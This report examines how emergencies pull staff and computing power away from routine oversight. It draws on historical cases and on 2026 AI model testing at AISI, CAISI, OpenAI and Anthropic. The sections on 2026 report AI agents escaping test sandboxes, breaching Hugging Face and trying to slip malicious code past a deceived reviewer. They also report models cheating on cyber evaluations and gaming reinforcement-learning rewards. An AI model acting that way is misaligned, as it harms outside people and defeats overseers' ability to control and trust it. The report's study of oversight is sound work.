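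Some problems grow even when nobody takes advantage of the reduced oversight. Poliovirus spreads the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it. The crews in Japan became less safe because they lost practice, not because they exploited the missing tests. Madoff had been deceiving his clients for years before the SEC's Washington office stopped examining him.

### The historical cases compared

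Oversight recovered soonest where the emergency had a clear end or a disaster forced leaders to act. Nigeria's Ebola outbreak ended on a known date, and the Navy restored its tests after 17 sailors died. The FBI, by contrast, could not say when the terrorist threat would end. Nobody at the SEC had clearly decided to drop the Madoff examination, so there was no decision to review.

The strength of the evidence depends partly on whether researchers had a similar case for comparison. Nguyen could compare FBI offices with each other, but the Pacific Fleet of 1941 has no counterpart that flew daily searches. Weak evidence of harm therefore does not mean the harm was small.

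Polio surveillance and drug-factory inspections form a single case, but they have separate rows in the table because the main reason the FDA stopped its inspections was that inspectors could not travel.

| Case | Trigger | What moved | Who decided | How long | Did it return? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Approaching war with Japan | Patrol aircraft kept for training and the war plan; codebreakers assigned to diplomatic messages | Kimmel and Bloch for the aircraft; Washington for the codebreakers | Ten days from the war warning for the aircraft; about a year for the codebreakers | Not before the attack | Weak to moderate: a search or more decoding might have given warning |
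| Seventh Fleet, 2015–2017 | Rising demand for ships, with no single emergency | Crews' time for training and tests | Fleet headquarters and operational commanders | At least two years | Yes, after the collisions | Moderate: crews were badly prepared, but the missed tests might not have revealed it |
| FBI after September 2001 | Terrorist attacks | Agents from drug, fraud and violent crime work | Headquarters for permanent moves; field managers for most loans | More than five years | Not by 2007 | Fairly strong: fraud rose more where offices moved more effort |
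| Madoff examination, 2004 | Mutual fund scandal | One examination team | Supervisors, without a clear decision to drop the case | About a year, until the files went to New York | No | Weak: New York carried out a similar examination and missed the fraud |
| Polio surveillance, 2014 and 2020 | Ebola and COVID-19 | Surveillance staff and laboratory capacity | Governments, the WHO and GPEI | About three months in Nigeria; a year or more in Guinea; varied in 2020 | Yes in Guinea; no overall decline in Nigeria; varied after 2020 | None found in Nigeria; fairly strong in Guinea; unclear for 2020 |
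| Drug-factory inspections, 2020 | COVID-19 travel limits | Very little, because this was mainly a suspension | FDA | More than two years for many foreign inspections | Only partly by 2022 | Weak: inspectors found more problems, but had also changed which factories they visited |

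## Government AI testing institutes in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the British and American institutes that test frontier models, AISI and CAISI, both faced an emergency. AISI stopped its riskiest tests for about two months while staff repaired its security. CAISI kept testing, but other officials in Washington made the urgent decisions, and its results seem to have had little influence.

### Size, money and permission to test

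The UK government set up AISI in 2023, and the institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff investigate what a model could do in the wrong hands and how easily someone could get around its safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile published in The Indian Express, reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing.

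CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI has about $80 million to $90 million a year, so the £360 million (about $480 million) must cover several years.

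Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI has about 100 people, CAISI has roughly 30 or fewer. ABC News reported in November that some CAISI staff had left.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Probably 30 or fewer |
| Yearly funding | About $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Tests completed | More than 30 frontier models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
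| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

The AISI testing figure comes from MLex (2025), and the CAISI figure comes from Edwards (2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The figures do not show which institute does more testing, because one model can go through several evaluations.

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, including some in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so testers can see what the model can do. Companies benefit because the institutes tell them about weaknesses they can fix.

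The voluntary system can work quickly. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. But a company can withhold its next model from AISI without breaking any legally binding agreement.

### The incident of July 2026

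In late July AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It tested seven AI models in 122 runs. In each run, a model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, and had to solve a security challenge. The testers gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

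AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began checking within minutes and found that an agent had been acting against people outside the test. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

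A review of every run found 19 such actions, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that several attempts had narrowly failed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These counts are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so one agent's behaviour could affect several later runs.

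The test was partly at fault. In some runs, the testers had set up the task wrongly, which made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond its instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had good reason to revisit it by 21 July, a week before the alert, when it reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

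Reviewing those internet settings would have been a small, routine check on the institute's own work. Missing that review created weeks of urgent work for the institute, the condition for the firefighting trap that Repenning and colleagues described in product development. However, the incident report does not list a staff shortage as a cause, so there is no evidence that earlier urgent work had displaced the review.

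### What stopped and what continued

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reported that the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. "Multiple AISI teams" worked on the repairs with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. They tightened the limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how they designed evaluations. Completing this first phase allowed AISI to resume most evaluation activity that week, about nine weeks after the alert.

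It is unclear how much testing had stopped. A pause in the "highest-risk cyber evaluations" sounds narrow, but resuming "most evaluation activity" suggests that much more had been on hold. Cutting off access to the most capable models in July would also have interrupted any test that used them, including tests unrelated to hacking. The date when staff regained access does not appear to be public. However, AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had less reason to stop those.

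Some testing continued. On 28 September, before the restart, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used simulations to test for the kind of behaviour seen in July, which Astra attempted more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Some of that testing may have happened before 28 July.

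The institute's blog, a rough measure of its wider output, has three posts from August and September 2026, one of them the incident report. It has five or six from the same months of 2025 and six from October 2026. The drop is consistent with a loss of staff time, but the numbers are small and posts often appear long after the work they describe.

There seems to be no public count of the reassigned staff or account of what they would otherwise have been doing, both of which matter for judging how much of this was diversion. Researchers who stopped testing models to help were diverted, while engineers who normally maintain the test systems would have been doing their usual job more urgently. The NCSC's support was partial backfilling, and may have taken time from the centre's own work.

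AISI suspended its most dangerous tests, and it would have had to do so even if it had given the staff nothing else to do, just as the FDA had to stop most foreign inspections in 2020. Moving the staff to repairs during the suspension took little away from testing, unless they could have run other tests or were kept on repairs after the suspended tests were safe to restart.

AISI had a strong case for stopping because agents under its control had targeted members of the public and it did not yet know why. Besides making repairs, staff began checking past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour, and on 23 October AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. AISI had also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident, although in August the two were still deciding its scope.

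The word "most" in the October announcement means something was still off, and AISI still had security work to do. But it had clearly restarted demanding cyber tests by 1 December, when it published results from a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

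The models had their safeguards off and faced no human defenders. A network setup error also gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI had promised extra checks on its tasks after July, so the error illustrates how much engineering time careful testing takes.

In response to the result, the NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments and said the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks unaided. GPT-6 Astra had been public for at least two months by then. If the pause delayed this test, defenders received the warning later than they could have. But AISI also had to build the new network with an outside company, and no published schedule shows which job took longer.

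### Models withheld from British testers

During the pause, AISI also lost access to some new models, for reasons unconnected with its security repairs.

| Date in 2026 | AISI's testing | Access to new models |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff discover the incident and stop related tests | |
| 1 September | Highest-risk cyber tests paused | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
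| 22 September | Highest-risk cyber tests paused | Anthropic and OpenAI launch models that they reportedly kept from AISI |
| 1 October | Most testing resumes that week | |
| 11 October | | The Telegraph reports that the US has dropped its request to withhold models |
| 12 October | Minister confirms tests of current models | |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not test before release. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had received it.

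Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models abroad until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had early access to GPT-6 Astra, so either OpenAI shared Astra after an American review or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

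AISI lost access to the models. No one moved its staff to other work, and a larger institute could not have tested the models either. Of the major American models named in these reports, AISI tested Astra and lacked access to the rest. There is no known case of a model that AISI could have tested before release but missed during the pause because its staff were busy with repairs.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited the breakthrough to a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology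 executives talk.

That statement left some doubt. The Indian Express noted that Narayan did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Gemini is also a Google product, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The December results provide no evidence about Anthropic, but they are better evidence about OpenAI, because AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off.

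The two interruptions are easy to confuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported Narayan's statement as meaning that testing had resumed after the American block. Eleven days earlier, AISI had announced its own resumption of testing after the security repairs. Someone who counted only the tests completed in September would see one drop and might blame the wrong cause.

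Better security can prevent another pause but cannot guarantee access. Narayan said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### CAISI and the June export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, had the technical staff to judge how dangerous the models were. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before that model went offline. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

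People outside CAISI made the decision. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Politico had named seven officials who took part in the White House's early discussions of Mythos, and none of them worked at CAISI. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it continued its testing and research as before. That same month, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

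These reports are evidence that officials bypassed CAISI, but not that they diverted its resources, because nobody has reported that its testers moved to emergency work. The closest historical parallel is the Army's radar on Oahu, whose operators detected the Japanese raid but could not get an officer to act on it.

Much of the evidence about influence comes from unnamed people, and outsiders cannot see which test results a cabinet member read. Officials may also have accepted CAISI's findings and still disagreed about export policy, which depends on foreign relations and commercial interests as well as on what a model can do.

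Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. It suggests that the British institute has been better at finding them. That may be right, but some of CAISI's testing is classified, so these public documents are an incomplete record of it.

CAISI's staff still produced technical work during the ban on publishing, and some of it reached the public through partners. In July, AISI's website carried a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October, Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's own reports had stopped.

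Being bypassed can make an institute more likely to have its testers diverted later. In the earlier arithmetic, an inspection was worth roughly *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance of finding a serious problem and *h* is the harm averted. That assumed somebody would act on the finding. If the chance of action is *q*, the value is *p* × *q* × *h*, plus the value of any extra care companies take because they expect a test. If *q* falls from 80% to 20%, the first term falls by three-quarters. A director asked to lend out testers would then struggle to explain what the government would lose by it.

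### One urgent request to a small office

There is no record of how CAISI divides its staff, but a hypothetical example shows why its size matters. Suppose CAISI has 20 people who test models and AISI has 60, roughly the reported ratio, and each government borrows eight testers for six weeks. The table shows the backlog in person-weeks when the testers return and how long the spare staff would need to clear it.

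| Share of testers needed for routine work | CAISI backlog | Time to clear | AISI backlog | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 person-weeks | 6 weeks | None | None |
| 95% | 42 person-weeks | 42 weeks | 30 person-weeks | 10 weeks |

In the second row, CAISI's routine work needs 19 people. Only 12 remain, so the office falls seven people short for six weeks. Once the others return, it has one spare person to clear a backlog of 42 person-weeks. AISI would have three spare people and a smaller backlog.

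Testers are not interchangeable, although the example treats them as if they were. An expert in biological weapons cannot easily take over a hacking test, and an office of about 30 people may have only one or two in each field. The SEC's New York office, for example, delayed its Madoff examination until one particular examiner was free. Borrowing two specialists from CAISI could stop all testing in their field, even if the office were still almost fully staffed.

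The backlog might also never appear. Unlike a kitchen inspection, which can be done six months late, a pre-release test loses much of its value once the model is public. If a company launches on schedule while the testers are diverted to a crisis, the office will probably move on to the next model and may not record the missed test as overdue.

However, the June emergency does not seem to have led to any large request for CAISI's staff. An office with little influence may keep its staff during a crisis because nobody thinks to ask for its help.

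*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing models before release. The government has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but Transformer reports that CAISI will likely have a crucial role in the White House's voluntary standards. More required reviews would use up CAISI's spare capacity. If the US again asked companies to wait for American tests before sharing models abroad, and CAISI ran those tests, a delay at CAISI would also delay AISI in London.

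In November, ABC News reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political pressure on CAISI's findings, while others hoped it would gain prominence and money. The change would bring the staff closer to the people most likely to send them urgent requests. CAISI had no permanent director to negotiate the terms. The administration had removed one in April after four days, and his successor had resigned after a few months, so the head of the parent institute was doing both jobs. Bills in Congress would give the centre a firmer legal basis and more money.

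AISI has the opposite problem. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the NCSC, so ministers are less likely to overlook its findings and more likely to want its help. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would join the NCSC and another department in developing ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Writing those plans need not take many people, but responding to a serious incident could require the specialists who test new models. Incidents may well cluster around new releases, when both jobs are most urgent. Nigeria's polio programme could lend out 34 WHO staff in 2014 because thousands of field workers remained, but the same number would be about a third of AISI's staff.

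## AI companies and outside testers under launch deadlines

AISI and CAISI can test only the models that companies give them access to. The companies also test their own models and invite outside evaluators such as METR to do so. Launch dates, customers' demand for computing power and security incidents compete with this work.

Launch dates have clearly left testers with less time. But the two best-documented staff transfers, at OpenAI in December 2025 and Anthropic in April 2026, mainly affected product work. There is no public record of a company taking computing power from testers to serve customers.

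### Days instead of weeks

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reported complaints from outside evaluators. Some had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks in the past. Evaluators often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Harder tests also needed so much computing power that they were becoming too expensive to run.

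Testing is becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $2 million to $4 million for a set of 40.

The cap on access has more to do with leverage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this caused all three problems, which is more convincing for access and time than for cost, since a legal right to test models would not reduce the cost of software flaws. The cap would count as diversion if a company had taken capacity from evaluators to serve paying customers, but Axios does not report that.

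The shorter testing periods are a loss of time, as in the Seventh Fleet, so hiring more evaluators would not make up for them.

A short deadline and a cap on model use make each other worse. Suppose four evaluators each need 2,000 runs to test a model, and they share a connection that allows 400 runs a day. Each gets 100 runs a day and needs 20 days. With only five days, each completes 500 runs. If the model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of catching it at least once is 86% in the full test and 39% in the short one.

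Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before launch. Tests at that stage would depend less on the launch date, but companies would have to give outsiders earlier access than many get now.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to research how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received close to that much, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

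OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings: 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of computing power. If the promised and reported percentages refer to the same total, OpenAI was behind schedule under the first two readings but not the third. But it disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months, long before the fourth year, when the third reading would have given the team most of its computing power.

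OpenAI broke this promise, or at least left it unfulfilled, but there is little evidence of diversion. Kahn's sources did not say what OpenAI used the chips for instead. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That suggests products had priority, but he did not identify any chips that were diverted.

Five sources agreed with Leike that the team's access to computing power had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts could be true, since an existing shortage could have worsened once the team lost Sutskever, its most influential advocate.

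Superalignment's work was also mostly research on future systems, and OpenAI had other people testing its current models. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised "rigorous testing" and emphasized models in development more than theoretical work. OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining 25 or so members within the company, and some may have gone into evaluation, though Kahn does not report where they went.

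### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people and that testers also had fewer resources.

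The summaries cannot establish diversion because they do not show where those resources went. GPT-4 may also be an unusually favorable starting point, since six months was a long time even then. A company that releases models more often would probably spend less time on each one.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. This plausibly explains part of the change, since computers can run thousands of tests overnight, but people still have to design new tests and interpret strange results. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and employees struggled to keep up with the data, so automation had apparently moved the bottleneck from running tests to reading the results.

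METR, an outside evaluator, gave more direct evidence of the harm. It tested OpenAI's o3 model that April "in a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR used only simple versions of the software that lets a model act as an agent and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so the test probably understated what o3 could do. The shortfall came from a lack of time, and METR did not report losing staff to other work.

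### "Code red"

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to the commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo in which he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects.

Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* lists the delayed projects as advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. It relies on the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo. Gizmodo adds that the plan included temporary transfers between teams. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Altman intended to delay the projects, not cancel them.

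None of these accounts mentions a safety or evaluation team, either as a source of staff or as one whose work would be delayed. They do not list every transfer, so a few testers might have moved without reporters hearing of it. But on the published evidence, OpenAI diverted people from some products to another. The accounts also mention improving ChatGPT's speed and reliability, which could require more chips, but they do not mention taking chips from testing.

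In his memo, Altman reportedly promised a new reasoning model for the following week. That launch could have put testers under pressure even if none of them moved to other work. There is no published evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests because of the code red.

### The cost of investigating the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

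OpenAI already had an automated system that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used the system on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The tests lacked this monitoring because OpenAI had put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest and had misjudged the risk, not because it had moved monitors away from them.

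OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, so a review of a small sample could easily have missed them.

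The table compares the two responses. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material reviewed | More than 7 billion logs by early August | 141,006 test runs in the first review |
| Computing power used for the review | 3 million chip-hours by early August | Not published |
| Staff time | Not published | Not published |
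| Testing paused | Frontier models' use of code and some tools in research, until staff approved each type of work | Hacking evaluations from 23 July, all running again by 31 August |
| Training paused | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Several weeks for higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks |

Fortune (2026) valued OpenAI's 3 million chip-hours at $4 million to $15 million. If OpenAI used them between 20 July, when it connected its own investigation to Hugging Face, and 5 August, when it presented the figure, that is about 7,800 chips running day and night. AI agents did much of the reading. OpenAI has not published how many people directed the agents or how it would otherwise have used the chips.

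OpenAI also wrote that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but it does not say how many people it moved or what their previous jobs were. If they all came from product teams, the incident increased oversight at the expense of new features, but if managers took some testers off planned evaluations, part of the move was diversion.

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic's staff relied on AI agents to search the records, and the search left out some tests that also had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. A slower first search might have caught it, but would have delayed the warning to the other three organisations.

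Accounts differ on what OpenAI stopped. Reuters reported a two-week pause in "model testing". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while smaller evaluations continued. It also says that many training and evaluation jobs for the upcoming Astra model were still on hold on 18 August, so the response did interrupt some testing. As at AISI that summer, most of the interruption came from suspending work for safety, not from moving testers to other tasks.

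### More work for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators had little control over these pauses. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of its unreleased models in late July and had resumed them by 31 August, but did not publish the exact restart date. It launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so any outside hacking test of that model before launch took place either before the pause or after the restart. It is unknown whether evaluators lost planned time on the model.

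The incidents also created new work for a small group of organisations. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported that they produced a 91-page analysis, although OpenAI had limited the request to events between 7 and 13 July. Anthropic and AISI also planned METR reviews. Examining past incidents could be taking METR's staff away from work on new models. No published account establishes that they postponed any test, and what they learn from the incidents could improve later tests.

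Anthropic now asks evaluators, before they start, to check that the test environment has no unintended internet access, have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. A person must also be available to respond when a monitor flags a problem. These precautions are sensible, and skipping some of them contributed to the July incidents. But an evaluator who has five days with a model and needs two for these checks loses 40% of the testing time, unless the company provides the test setup earlier.

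A problem at one evaluator can also affect several developers. Anthropic's three incidents all involved test environments from the evaluator Irregular, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access. Country News reported that OpenAI disclosed a similar error in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's agents. Because there are so few specialist evaluators, developers may find it hard to replace one while it fixes a problem.

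### Staff and computing power moved towards safety

The largest published staff transfer at an AI company in 2026 moved people into protective work. In April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security.

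Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers worked full-time for two to three months, the spring effort took roughly 25 to 38 person-years, not including the response to the July incidents.

Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially those run by outsiders. The company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A company can add staff to safety work and still give a particular check too little attention.

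By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than its staff and software could check them for faults, such as ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the checking system. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and returned them to use only after repairs.

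The Seventh Fleet kept sending ships out while its tests fell behind, whereas Anthropic stopped adding work until its checks could catch up. Even with the freeze, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use. This was a milder version of the Navy's habit of approving almost every exception.

OpenAI also accepted delays. It paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), although work on products for customers continued. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. It had also found early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy, which committed it to pausing development at that level.

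As OpenAI moved paused work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to either confirm that the alarm is false or pause the activity. If false alarms are frequent, they will interrupt other safety work.

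These measures are better evidence of commitment than a general promise, because they took up the companies' time and chips. They don't show whether testing teams grew, and neither company's account includes the size of its evaluation staff or its testing budget.

It is also hard to tell how long safety work delayed a launch. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and GPT-6 Astra was public by about the start of October. Outsiders cannot calculate the delay without an earlier planned launch date to compare against.

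## Arrangements meant to keep oversight running in a crisis

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic put safety work ahead of some launches, but their leaders could decide differently next time. Legislators and agencies have tried to protect routine oversight in ways that depend less on managers' goodwill. Some set a legal minimum number of inspections, and others reserve staff for it, create separate overseers for an emergency, or limit how long staff can be loaned out.

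### Legal minimums

The US Mine Act of 1977 requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA managers who lend inspectors to other work still cannot legally let these inspections lapse.

Fatal accidents at the Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines tested this rule in fiscal year 2006. MSHA needed teams to investigate the accidents and others to review its own conduct, and many of their members came from the division that inspects coal mines. An audit of the division by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007), reports that MSHA missed 147 required inspections in fiscal year 2006, at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines. About 7,500 miners worked at those mines.

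A long-standing shortage of inspectors probably contributed more to the missed inspections than the accidents did, though MSHA called the year an aberration and partly blamed the accidents. The number of coal inspectors fell from 605 in 2002 to 496 in 2006, while the number of major coal-cutting machines in use, a measure of inspectors' workload, rose by 9%. Southern West Virginia accounted for 125 of the missed inspections and had the fewest inspectors per machine of any district. The Aracoma accident happened there, but the districts containing Sago and Darby missed only three inspections between them.

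Although the law did not prevent the shortfall, it let auditors count it mine by mine. Nobody could count the fraud cases that the FBI never opened after 2001.

The minimum may also have influenced what MSHA kept going during the pandemic. About 100 of its 750 inspectors were at high risk from COVID-19 and stayed away from mines. By May 2020, according to the Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2020), the agency had suspended five kinds of enforcement work and reduced 13 others, including its mine emergency operations. It kept 15 at full capacity, including the regular inspections required by law.

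A quota fixes the number of inspections but not the work that goes into each one. Suppose 10 inspectors, each working 200 days a year, must inspect 100 mines four times a year, and a thorough inspection takes five days. The inspections use all 2,000 working days. If an emergency takes three inspectors away for the whole year, the other seven have 1,400 days. They can still complete all 400 inspections by spending three and a half days on each, which keeps the completion rate at 100% even though time in the mines falls by 30%.

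The Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, where miners died in August 2007, had received all seven of its required inspections in the previous two fiscal years. The auditors checked those inspections against a list of 68 critical activities and found no record that 16% of the activities had been done. A supervisor had judged one inspection incomplete and unsatisfactory. In the last inspection before the deaths, the inspector had dated the form for evaluating the roof-control plan about four months before the inspection began, and could not explain why. A missing record does not prove that an inspector skipped the check, and the audit did not establish that better inspections would have prevented the deaths. MSHA's head objected that inspectors should spend their limited time on hazards rather than paperwork, but without those records a supervisor cannot tell a thorough inspection from a hurried one.

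An agency can also meet a quota by changing what it counts. MSHA reported that it had completed 100% of its mandatory inspections in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that the agency had left 1,589 undone between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. In 982 cases, an inspector had arrived at a mine that was not operating, and MSHA used the attempted visit to cancel the requirement. The agency argued that such a visit could replace an inspection. Some failed visits are unavoidable because inspectors may not warn a mine that they are coming, but a mine that is idle one day may have people underground the next. The shortfall was about 2% of the inspections the auditors analysed, and they did not estimate how much of it the pandemic caused.

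The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU code of practice, which suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. This minimum has the same weakness as the mine quota, since a company could allow 20 days but limit how many tests an evaluator can run.

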